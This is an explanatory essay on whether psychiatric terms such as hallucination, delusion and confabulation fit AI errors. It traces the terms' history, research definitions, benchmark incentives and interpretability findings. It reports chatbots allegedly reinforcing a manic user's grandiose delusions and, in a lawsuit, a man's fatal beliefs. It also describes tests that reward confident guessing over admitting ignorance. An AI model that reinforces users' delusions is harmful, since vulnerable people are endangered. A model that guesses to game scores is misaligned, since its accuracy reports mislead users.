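# Hallucination, delusion and psychosis: clinical words for AI failures and their effect on public and policy understanding

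## What the clinical words mean and how a metaphor carries meaning

Hallucination, delusion and psychosis are psychiatric terms for ways in which a person can lose touch with reality. Since chatbots came into wide use, people have also applied these words to artificial intelligence, in two ways. "Hallucination" has become the common name for a false or unsupported statement that an AI model produces. "AI psychosis" is a popular label for psychotic symptoms, such as delusions, that appear or get worse while a person is using a chatbot, and it suggests that the chatbot is the cause. Whether either use is a good one depends on the clinical meanings, which are narrower than the everyday ones.

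### The clinical terms

ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, defines a hallucination as a perception in any of the senses that occurs without the appropriate external stimulus (reproduced in CISMeF's *Hallucinations*, an entry in Rouen University Hospital's medical catalogue). Someone alone in a quiet room who hears a voice criticising her is hallucinating. Hallucinations of hearing are the most common, according to Barisas, Speed and Sedlak in *Hallucinations*, a Johns Hopkins guide for clinicians, and healthy people can also hallucinate as they fall asleep or wake up. Barisas and colleagues write that a person with a true hallucination is convinced the experience is real, whereas under ICD-11 the person may recognise it as unreal.

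In an illusion, a person misperceives a real stimulus. Barisas and colleagues give the example of a crack in the floor that looks like a snake. CISMeF's *Illusions* describes people hearing voices in the sound of running water.

ICD-11, as quoted in CISMeF's *Delusion*, describes a delusion as a belief that is demonstrably untrue or not shared by others, which the person holds with conviction and which contrary evidence changes only briefly or not at all. Beliefs that the person's culture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of religious faith, do not count. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), in *Understanding Psychosis*, gives the example of people who believe that someone on television is sending them special messages. Such viewers may see and hear the broadcast accurately, but they draw a false conclusion from it.

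These criteria vary between manuals and have exceptions. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* quotes the definition in DSM-5, a diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, which requires the belief to be false. ICD-11 also admits a belief that nobody else shares. But a delusion can happen to be true. *Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology* gives the example of someone who is sure that the authorities are secretly watching him and finds proof of it in every trivial event, but who may by coincidence be right. Chen-MacLean and Ruble, in *Delusions*, another Johns Hopkins guide, add that the belief is specific to the patient. A belief in UFOs, which many people share, is generally not a delusion.

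Psychosis is the broader word. NIMH uses it for a collection of symptoms in which a person has lost some contact with reality, typically delusions and hallucinations, sometimes with incoherent speech. It can occur with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and severe depression, but also with lack of sleep, some prescription medicines and drug misuse. NIMH cites estimates that 15 to 100 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* reprints a former patient's memory of an episode. The patient stood still in a bedroom all night to resist the devil, sending out love and peace by thought, and at sunrise came to believe that Ramona, the representative of Mars, wanted revenge and had entered the patient's body.

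Confabulation is the filling of gaps in memory with fabricated or distorted memories, without any conscious intention to deceive, according to the ICD-11 definition given in World Of Taxonomy's *Confabulation*. Bortolotti's *Stranger than Fiction* (2017) describes Henry, a man with damage to the frontal part of his brain who has been married for 30 years. Asked how long he has been married, he says four months. Asked how he can already have four children, he says that they are adopted, which they are not. Henry believes both answers, and he produced the second to defend the first. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, records the phrase "honest lying" for confabulation. Bortolotti also applies the word to healthy people who explain choices whose causes they cannot observe. In a study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson, participants choosing among four identical pairs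 of stockings tended to take the pair furthest to the right, and then gave its softness or colour as the reason.

ICD-11 sorts these symptoms by what has gone wrong. It classes hallucinations and illusions as disturbances of perception (Find-A-Code, *MB27 Symptoms or signs involving perceptual disturbance*) and delusions as disturbances of thought content (Find-A-Code, *MB26 Symptoms or signs involving content of thought*). Confabulation is coded MB21.3, close to amnesia at MB21.1 (CISMeF, *Amnesia*). Disorders of perception concern what a person sees or hears, disorders of belief what they conclude, and disorders of memory what they recall. The line between belief and memory is the least clear. StatPearls notes that contradicting a patient can prompt further confabulation, much as a delusion survives evidence, and that research has not conclusively separated confabulation from delusion.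 They may lie on one spectrum.

### The invented court case and the secret mission

A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents may get a case that no court ever decided, complete with named parties, a court, a date and a ruling that suits the argument. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that on November 24, 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney for being dishonest about citing four such cases in a lawsuit against the city, and for other violations.

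The same process produces the invented case and a correct answer. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Gemini, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, developers run large amounts of text through the program and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that it assigns a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Further training steers it towards answers that people find useful. When a user types a question, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. It picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. After a surname and "v.", another surname is likely, then a volume number, the abbreviation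 of a series of law reports, a page and a year. Each token can be probable even if the finished citation refers to no real case, because no step in this basic loop checks whether the case exists. (Many chatbots can also run searches, which add real documents to the text the program works from.) Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, suggest that the element of chance in the output likely accounts for such errors. That can only be part of the explanation, since a program that always chose the most probable token could still cite a case that does not exist.

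Reinforcing a user's belief that he has a secret mission is a different sort of failure. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and later consulted it about deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He was convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe against the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. According to the paper, ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He contacted several politicians with his ideas before he entered a psychiatric ward. The mania and delusions faded gradually after his discharge, and seven months later he had no symptoms and a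 full-time job.

His belief fits what ICD-11 calls a grandiose delusion. CISMeF's *Grandiose delusion* defines this as a delusion that inflates the person's worth, power, knowledge or identity, or that gives the person a special tie to a god or someone famous. It is harder to say how much the chatbot contributed. We cannot tell from one case whether he would have stayed well without it, and he was near the age, late teens to mid-twenties, at which NIMH says psychosis often begins.

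In a lawsuit against Google, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, alleges a similar but fatal course. According to the complaint, as summarised in Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), Gavalas started using the company's chatbot Gemini for ordinary purposes such as help with his writing, and his crisis came after two months of chat. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the further allegation that he came to believe Gemini was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport, and that he went there with knives to intercept a truck that never appeared. He killed himself a few days later. Google answered that Gemini had made clear to him that it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline.

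In the court case, the fault is in the output. Anyone can find it by looking up the citation, without knowing the state of mind of the person who typed the question. A lawyer who trusts the citation has a false belief, but it is an ordinary one, which she will drop when the other side cannot find the case. In the secret mission, the fault is in what the man believed. His conviction could well have survived even if someone had corrected every false sentence in his chat log, because resistance to evidence is part of what makes a belief a delusion. The word "delusion" describes his belief, which ChatGPT's replies may have helped cause.

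### Source, target and settled second senses

A metaphor applies a word from one domain, the source, to another, the target. People carry over some of their associations with the source and lose sight of some features of the target. When a newspaper says a company is bleeding money, the source is the body and the target is the company's accounts. The phrase makes the loss sound urgent, and fatal if nobody stops it. It obscures the fact that somebody else is receiving the money and that the managers may have chosen to spend it.

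When "hallucination" describes the invented court case, the metaphor's source is disordered perception and its target is a string of text. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, explain that researchers borrowed the word because a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real. The faulty text likewise reads as fluent and well grounded, so readers do not easily spot it. The likeness holds, but a clinical hallucination seems real to the person who has it, whereas the invented case seems real to the lawyer who reads it.

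Smith and colleagues object that the word "hallucination" implies that the model perceives and is conscious, although a language model has no sensory experience that it could mistake for a real one. The word also suggests a temporary lapse from normal working, which hides the fact that the model produces true and false citations through the same steps. It also leaves out the lawyer who filed the citation without checking it.

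Unwanted associations of this kind can wear off. A virus in biology is an infectious particle that reproduces inside living cells, and in computing it is a program that copies itself into other programs. The resemblance is still visible, and computing also borrowed "infect" and "quarantine", but technicians apply "virus" by its computing definition and don't take it to mean that the computer is ill. "Memory" has moved further from its source. Computer memory is hardware that holds data at numbered addresses and returns exactly what a program wrote there, which Henry's memory could not do, and few people who compare laptops by their gigabytes of memory are thinking about recollection. A borrowed word has settled into a second sense once people can decide whether it applies without going back to the original meaning.

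"Hallucination" is partway to becoming an ordinary technical term, as "virus" has for computers. Researchers on language generation use it for text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source material, though Ji and colleagues found that the definition varies from task to task. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in an attorney's filings. Such errors can be counted by checking the filings against legal sources, without a theory of machine perception. Court News Ohio, however, still puts quotation marks around "hallucinated". The word may be held back partly because a chatbot, unlike a laptop with a virus, answers in sentences and refers to itself as "I", which gives readers some reason to take a psychological word about it literally.

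### Anthropomorphism by description and by design

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to nonhuman things. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two sources of it. Anthropomorphism by description comes from the words that people such as journalists, politicians and copy-editors use about a system, while anthropomorphism by design comes from the language and other attributes that developers build into it.

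Inie and colleagues sort humanising descriptions into four classes, which present the machine as a thinker (it "believes"), an agent (it "chooses"), a living body (it has "neurons") or a speaker (it "tells"). The classes overlap, as with "sees", which implies both a body and a mind. "Hallucinate" would imply both too, because only something that can perceive can hallucinate.

Gemini's synthetic voice comes from the product's design, not from the verbs reporters choose. According to the lawsuit, Gavalas talked to it as if it were his "AI wife". Changing "the chatbot hallucinated a case" to "the chatbot produced a false citation" doesn't alter the product, and the press can go on describing a program as a mind even after its developer removes its name and voice. "AI psychosis" attributes nothing human to the machine, at least for people who know that the psychosis is the user's. Someone who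 meets the phrase for the first time may well think that the AI has lost touch with reality.

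## How "hallucination" became the name for model errors

Computer scientists used the word "hallucination" for more than thirty years before ChatGPT appeared, at first for something they wanted a program to do. One field after another then began using it for a fault, though some people still use it in the favourable sense.

### Fingerprints and faces

In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, Mjolsness (1986) tried to clean up fingerprint images. Matching systems compare the points where ridges branch or end, and sweat pores and other blemishes create false ones. Mjolsness wanted a neural network (a set of simple connected units that adjust to one another until they settle) whose stable states would be clean ridge patterns. He planned first to have the network produce plausible fingerprint-like patterns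 from random input, which he called "hallucination", and then to modify it so that a noisy print led to a similar clean pattern. He reported that he did not get a satisfactory two-dimensional network. His use of the word is unusually close to the clinical one, because it describes producing a fingerprint pattern with no fingerprint as input.

In *Hallucinating Faces* (1999), Baker and Kanade used the word for adding detail to a picture. Their program learned how brightness typically changes across a face seen from the front, then used that expectation to enlarge small images, producing 16 to 64 times as many pixels from as few as two or three pictures. They wrote that the additional pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated". In *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002), they called the method a "hallucination or recogstruction algorithm" and reported significantly better results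 than existing methods on faces and printed text.

Detail of this kind is an educated guess. It can bring the enlarged face closer to the real one on average, but it cannot recover a scar that left no trace in the small image. A detective who treated the enlarged face as evidence would make much the same mistake as a lawyer who trusts an invented case.

Mjolsness used the word "hallucination" in a title in 1986, and Baker and Kanade used it in a 1999 technical report. Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024) therefore give too late a date in *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language), where they trace the earliest documented use to Baker and Kanade's 2000 conference paper.

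### From useful detail to fault

In the 2000s, some machine translation researchers were already using "hallucination" to describe a failure, while computer vision researchers still used the word with approval. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy applied it to a language model in a blog post, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, which was mainly about how well an early kind of text generator worked. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues recount that he used the word for web addresses the program had made up.

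Researchers soon found more problems in translation systems built on neural networks. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, a review of how different fields define the term, quote a 2017 description of translations that were fluent but unrelated to the input. A group at Google then used the word in the title of a paper, *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. Such errors are hard for users to detect because they usually cannot read the original and can judge the translation only by its fluency.

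In 2018, *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, by Anna Rohrbach and colleagues, brought the unfavourable sense to image captioning. If a program describes a photograph of an empty lawn as "a dog on a lawn", it has hallucinated the dog. Computer vision researchers, who had welcomed invented pixels, now used the same word for invented objects. Whether invention is welcome depends mostly on what people want from the program. Someone enlarging a blurred face wants detail that the picture lacks, but a caption is meant to describe only what the picture shows.

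The favourable use of "hallucination" continued alongside its use for errors. Researchers deliberately "hallucinate" extra training examples for a language program, and biochemists do the same when they use AI to design proteins that do not occur in nature. Nobody in either case mistakes the output for a record of something that already exists.

### Chatbots, newspapers and dictionaries

AI companies were using the word "hallucination" for chatbot errors before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. When Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". On November 15, 2022, Meta published Galactica, a model for scientific writing, with a notice that language models are "prone to hallucinate text". Meta withdrew the model two days later, after complaints about offensive and inaccurate output.

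Newspapers took up "hallucination" within months of ChatGPT's launch, and by May 2023 the *New York Times* was using it for chatbots' false answers. The technology press had used the term earlier with another meaning. A 2018 *Wired* headline about AI's "hallucination problem" referred to images that attackers had altered so that a program would detect objects that were not there. The Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense of "hallucinate" in 2023 and made the verb its word of the year that November. Maleki and colleagues report that searches for the word on Dictionary.com rose by 46% over the year. They also found hardly any definitions of AI hallucination from outside computer science that predated ChatGPT's launch. Doctors, lawyers and teachers therefore learned the term as a name for chatbot errors, without knowing that it had once described something useful.

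### Unfaithful to a source or false about the world

The technical definitions come largely from work on summaries and translations, where the output can be compared with a source text. In 2020, Joshua Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations in automatic summaries into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. As Narayanan Venkit and colleagues define the terms, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. Neither definition depends on whether the output is true.

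Suppose a model has to summarise an article that says only that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932 and carries road and rail traffic. The table shows whether each of three possible sentences counts as a hallucination under three definitions in use. The broadest factual definition covers any false statement, while a narrower one covers only false statements made with confidence.

| Sentence in the summary | Unfaithful to the article | Any false statement | Confident false statement |
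|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1942." | Yes (intrinsic) | Yes | Yes |
| "The bridge, which has a steel arch, opened in 1932." | Yes (extrinsic) | No | No |
| "I am not sure, but I think the bridge opened in 1942." | Yes (intrinsic) | Yes | No |

The steel arch is real, but the article does not mention it. Researchers have found such cases in practice, and Meng Cao and colleagues named a paper after them, *Hallucinated but Factual!* A summary can also be faithful but false, as it would be if the article had misprinted the year as 1923 and the model had copied the misprint.

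Whether faithfulness to a source or truth matters more depends on the task. A clerk summarising a witness statement should not correct the witness or add facts from elsewhere, even accurate ones, because the summary should record what the witness said. A student asking when a bridge opened wants the right year, even if an article gives a different one.

When a user asks a chatbot a question without supplying a source text, the answer has no source to be unfaithful to. One solution is to treat the training data as the source. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, citing the 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues, describe hallucination as reference to things or statements that lack supporting examples in the training data. By that definition, a model that repeats a popular misconception is not hallucinating, because the training data contain many examples of it. The definition is also hard for users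 to apply, since few of them can search a model's training data.

### Counting the definitions

To measure how much researchers disagreed, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' 2024 audit searched mainly the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, for papers released up to April 2024. They found 164 and kept the 103 that dealt substantively with hallucination. Only 44 of these (42.7%) define the word, and only 29 follow a previously published framework. The team broke the definitions down into attributes, such as contradicting the source, sounding confident or making no sense, and counted 31 different combinations. One definition they quote covers only false information that the input does not support. Another covers "exceedingly confident, yet erroneous" assertions, and a third includes nonsense that sounds plausible.

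The preferred definition also varied by task. Work on machine translation mostly concerned extrinsic hallucination, while work on conversation also considered whether output agreed with real-world facts. Only 3 of the 103 papers acknowledged that the word has a meaning in society beyond its technical one, and none built on that meaning.

Researchers measured hallucination in 87 of the 103 papers, and in at least 43 of those they did not define it. The audit may be a little harsh here, because a measure can serve as a working definition. For example, researchers who count the objects named in a caption but missing from the picture have made their meaning fairly clear.

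The measures differ as much as the definitions. Of the papers that measured hallucination, 35.2% used statistical scores, of which there were 25 kinds. Another 26.1% used specially built datasets or models, 10.2% used human judges, and 28.4% combined human judgement with statistics. Some statistical scores, such as ROUGE, reward overlap between the output and a reference text. A summary that says "The bridge opened in 1942" would score well even if the year were wrong, because its other four words match the correct sentence.

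Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases, covering medicine, engineering and other fields beyond computer science, for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. Of 3,753 records, 333 gave a definition of AI hallucination, either their own or one taken from another paper. The review found no consistent definition among them, even within a single task. For machine translation, different researchers described hallucinations as "fluent but irrelevant", as "fluent but inadequate" and as abnormal and unrelated to the input. These descriptions cover different faults, since a translation that drops half a sentence is inadequate but what remains may still be relevant.

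The review's comparisons between fields are less reliable because the team used ChatGPT 3.5 to extract the key points of each field's definitions. The team also narrowed its searches in the largest databases to keep the work manageable, and says it may have missed some definitions. Neither problem affects the main finding, because a few conflicting definitions are enough to show that there is no standard one.

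### What practitioners said, and a percentage that lost its base

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also surveyed people who work with language models, most of them academics. They recruited by email, direct message and social media, and approached people at 15 universities picked at random from a ranking of the top 100 in the United States. Of 223 responses, 171 were complete enough to use. More than 92% of respondents called hallucination a weakness of the models, and about 12% connected it with creativity. The team sorted respondents' definitions of hallucination into 12 frameworks, most of them about factual accuracy or faithfulness to the input.

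The survey then asked whether respondents had another term in mind. According to the paper, 54.32% preferred "hallucination" or had no other term to offer. Because the figure combines these two groups, it doesn't show how many respondents preferred the word.

The paper goes on to report that 40.46% mentioned "fabrication" as a better term. This is a share of the remaining responses, not of all of them. It comes to about 18% of everyone who answered, or some 30 people. The question had also offered "fabrications" and "confabulations" as examples, which probably led some respondents to those words. (The percentages fit a total of 162 respondents better than 171: 88 out of 162 is 54.32%, and no whole number out of 171 gives that figure. The difference hardly matters for the result.)

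*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) drops this qualification and reports that 40.46% of researchers in the survey preferred "fabrication", more than double the actual share. The survey shows that a sizeable minority would choose another word, but not that the profession is ready to abandon "hallucination".

### Whether researchers agree more now

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues published the most recent survey of how researchers use "hallucination". They classified the term's meaning in 91 papers on text models that had the word in their titles, drawn from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. It meant any factual error in 40% of the papers, a confident or plausible-sounding error in 35%, unfaithfulness to a source in 21%, and inconsistency within a single answer in 4%.

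No single definition has a majority, but three quarters of the papers define hallucination by factual error, and only about a fifth judge the output against a source. Researchers may have moved from asking whether a text is faithful to its source to asking whether it is true, which would make sense now that chatbots are the main concern. The evidence for this shift is thin, though, because the 2024 audit covered different papers, including work on images, and classified them differently. Kim and colleagues cite that audit as evidence that the share of papers defining the term has fallen steadily since 2021, but the audit reports a single share for all 103 papers, with no breakdown by year.

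Two surveys published in journals in 2025 also divide the subject differently. Lei Huang and colleagues separate errors of fact from failures of faithfulness. Yue Zhang and colleagues distinguish output that conflicts with the user's input, with its own context or with facts. If a chatbot gives the bridge's opening year as 1932 and then as 1942 two paragraphs later, its output conflicts with its own context. But both surveys first circulated in 2023, so they are better evidence that the old divisions persist than that new ones are forming.

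Researchers now disagree most sharply over whether a wrong answer still counts as a hallucination if the model expresses doubt. Kim and colleagues put this question to 24 researchers who had first-authored papers on hallucination. All but one said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so. The sample is small, but it suggests that more researchers accept the distinction than make it in their papers.

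Kim and colleagues propose to count only confident errors as hallucinations, and to sort them by rewording the question and asking it again. If the model answers at least one rewording correctly, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from an experiment in which people were asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They answered "two", although they knew that it was Noah who took the animals. If every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt, Kim and colleagues call the error a confabulation. They borrow the clinical term because they suspect that the model, like a patient with a gap in memory, lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it. If no answer is right but at least one states that the model does not know, they count the case as expressed uncertainty, not as a hallucination.

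They tried this on trivia questions with two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and found the labels reasonably stable after about ten rewordings. The distinction has practical value. Seven methods that detect hallucinations by estimating uncertainty had an average successful correction rate of 29.5% for semantic illusions and 3.9% for confabulations. The same methods gave their highest hallucination scores to cases of expressed uncertainty, which this definition does not count as hallucinations.

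However, the labels do not quite match the definition, because they depend on the model's answers to all the rewordings, while a user normally asks once. A model may give a confident but false answer to the original question, answer none of the rewordings correctly and admit ignorance in only one. Its error then counts as expressed uncertainty, although the user saw none. This greatly affects the totals. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know", the share of wrong answers labelled as hallucinations fell from 98% to 68%.

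Developers who report a hallucination rate can therefore change it without making a model more accurate. If they trained a chatbot to put "I am not sure, but" in front of its wrong guesses, its rate would fall under a definition that requires confidence and stay the same under one that counts every factual error. Users would still get the wrong year for the bridge, but with a warning that it might be wrong.

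## Do language models hallucinate, hold delusions or become psychotic?

A chatbot that lacks information about when a bridge opened often gives a wrong year instead of answering "I don't know". Whether a clinical word fits this behaviour depends on what causes the error, which researchers now partly understand.

### Where false statements come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint mainly from OpenAI, proves that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true.

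Their proof links writing statements to an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off, and as invalid otherwise. If the test material is half genuine text and half random errors, then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of invalid ones) − δ

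Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their share of the training text. For birthdays both subtracted terms are small, because each person has 364 wrong dates against two acceptable answers (the right date and "I don't know"), and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones.

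Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn. For arbitrary facts like these, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a net are each the only one of their species there, the chance that the next butterfly caught belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, text in which many birthdays appear only once has probably left out many others, and the model can only guess those.

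This minimum error rate applies to models immediately after pretraining. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise printed "I don't know" would make no such errors.

Rarity does not explain every error either. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that chatbots are notorious for inventing references, even though other texts tend to mention a published article many times. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The same may be true of invented court cases, since lawyers cite the leading precedents repeatedly.

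Other errors arise from how a model receives text. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. A related model that wrote out the letters before answering correctly counted one D. Some false statements are copied from the training text.

### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to reduce such errors, and compare versions by their scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right about the bridge. Guessing scores 0.4 points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing gives the better score. If the test deducted 3 points for a wrong answer, guessing would score 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points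 on average, and abstaining would give the better score.

If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L ÷ (1 + L). A penalty of 3 sets that threshold at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula yields 3, the figure in the journal version.) With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score.

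OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model first, although it made almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 3 and an abstention scored 0, the older model would have averaged about −2.0 points a question and the newer one about −0.6. Both would have scored higher by never answering, though neither had been told about a penalty.

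For the journal version, the team did state the scoring rule with each question. It tested four leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but all still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. The team also tried a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the questions did not mention the scoring rule, this safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its average score at a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.28.

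Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". This shows that guessing improves a model's score on these tests, but not how much of today's error rate the tests have caused. Developers can also resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released a model that abstained on half the questions and scored slightly lower for accuracy.

### How a model comes to answer or decline

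Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, declines to answer questions. They looked for "features", patterns of internal activity that tend to occur with a particular concept. One group of features, active by default when a user asks a question, pushes the model towards replying that it can't answer. If the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this group and the model answers. If the name is unfamiliar, as with Michael Batkin, the default features stay active and the model declines. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model stated that Batkin plays chess.

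The same thing can happen without interference. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined when they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers. Karpathy's name weakly activated some of the "known" features, and when the researchers suppressed these strongly enough, Haiku declined for him too. Apparently the name was familiar enough to switch off the default, although the model did not have the answer.

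Lindsey and colleagues caution that they found only part of the mechanism. They often had to push features far beyond their usual strength to change an answer, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten smaller models from five families on answerable and unanswerable questions. Before each model produced its first token, they compared its scores for the most likely token that would begin an answer and the most likely token that would begin an abstention. The answer score minus the abstention score was higher for the answerable question in about 81% of random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question. Still, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components that favour answering acted early in the computation,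 and those that favour abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the outcome.

Haiku, by contrast, abstained by default and answered only when something switched that default off. Both accounts may be right, since the models and methods differ. Both describe models that answer despite internal signals that they should not.

### Testing the word "hallucination"

The argument against calling these errors hallucinations is that a model perceives nothing, produces its errors by the same process as its correct answers, and has no experience that it could mistake for reality.

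The claim that a model perceives nothing holds for the invented court case. A typed question doesn't show the chatbot the court's records, so it has nothing to misperceive. Kalai and colleagues, who use the word "hallucination" throughout, accept that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". The claim is weaker for programs that work from images or sound. A captioning program that reports a dog on an empty lawn is wrong about a scene that a camera recorded.

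Whisper, OpenAI's program for turning speech into text, sometimes inserts words that nobody said, especially when the recording contains silence or unclear speech. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), mental health researchers in the Netherlands, argue that "hallucination" suits these errors better than it suits those of chatbots. People, too, are more prone to hear voices when the signal is poor. Each decibel of hearing loss multiplies the odds of auditory hallucinations by 1.02, so a loss of 30 decibels raises them by about 80%. The paper also draws a weaker parallel between the voices that patients hear, which are often abusive, and Whisper's invented passages, 38% of which contain violence, sexual innuendo, stereotypes or other explicit harm. De Boer and colleagues trace this harmful content to regularities in Whisper's training data, not to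 anything like a sense of threat.

Whisper perceives, and sometimes gets it wrong, if perceiving means using a signal from a sensor to work out what is there. If perception also requires conscious experience, the claim that models perceive nothing depends entirely on the claim that they experience nothing.

The clinical distinctions are still useful. The table lists four machine errors, each with the description that would fit a person in a comparable position.

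| Error | What the system received | Closest description if a person did this |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot cites a case that no court decided | A typed question | A guess, a lie or a confabulation, depending on the person's state of mind |
| A captioning program calls a bush a dog | A photograph of a bush | An illusion |
| A captioning program adds a dog to an empty lawn | A photograph with nothing like a dog in it | A hallucination, if the person seemed to see the dog |
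| A transcription program inserts a sentence | A recording of silence | A hallucination, if the person seemed to hear the words |

The program could also have mentioned a dog on the empty lawn only because captions that mention lawns often mention dogs. That would have little to do with vision, and a person who did the same would be guessing.

It is broadly true that correct and false outputs share a process, since next-token prediction produces both real and false citations. Haiku's answer about Karpathy slightly complicates this, because researchers could identify the internal signal that allowed the error. But the same signal also allows correct answers, as it did for Michael Jordan.

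Producing true and false answers by the same process would not distinguish models from people, however. De Boer and colleagues describe a theory in which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and combines the prediction with the incoming signal. People hallucinate when the prediction carries too much weight. If that is right, ordinary sight and hallucination also come from the same process, yet nobody would conclude that patients do not hallucinate. The shared process better supports the narrower point that a chatbot's false answer need not be a sign of a breakdown. OpenAI's summary lists the belief that hallucinations are "a mysterious glitch" among common misconceptions. The word "hallucination" may encourage that belief, though the summary does not say so.

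Under ICD-11, a person can hallucinate a voice while knowing that it is unreal, so a hallucination requires an experience but not the belief that it is real. De Boer and colleagues say that Whisper does not hear voices but calculates which words are likely, and they call the resemblance "functional rather than experiential". That is a good reason to deny that Whisper hallucinates in the clinical sense, but it assumes that such programs have no experience, which nobody can yet test directly.

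An invented court case would not be a hallucination even if the chatbot were conscious. A chatbot that lacks a citation and produces a likely one is doing the same thing as a student who writes down a plausible date in an exam, and the student is conscious but isn't hallucinating. The argument against using the word for text-only errors therefore requires only the premise about perception. The premise about experience is needed for the words inserted by Whisper.

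### The reply from technical usage

Researchers can reply that none of this matters, because they no longer use "hallucination" in its psychiatric sense. Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood, and the proof they build on that definition does not require a model to see or hear anything.

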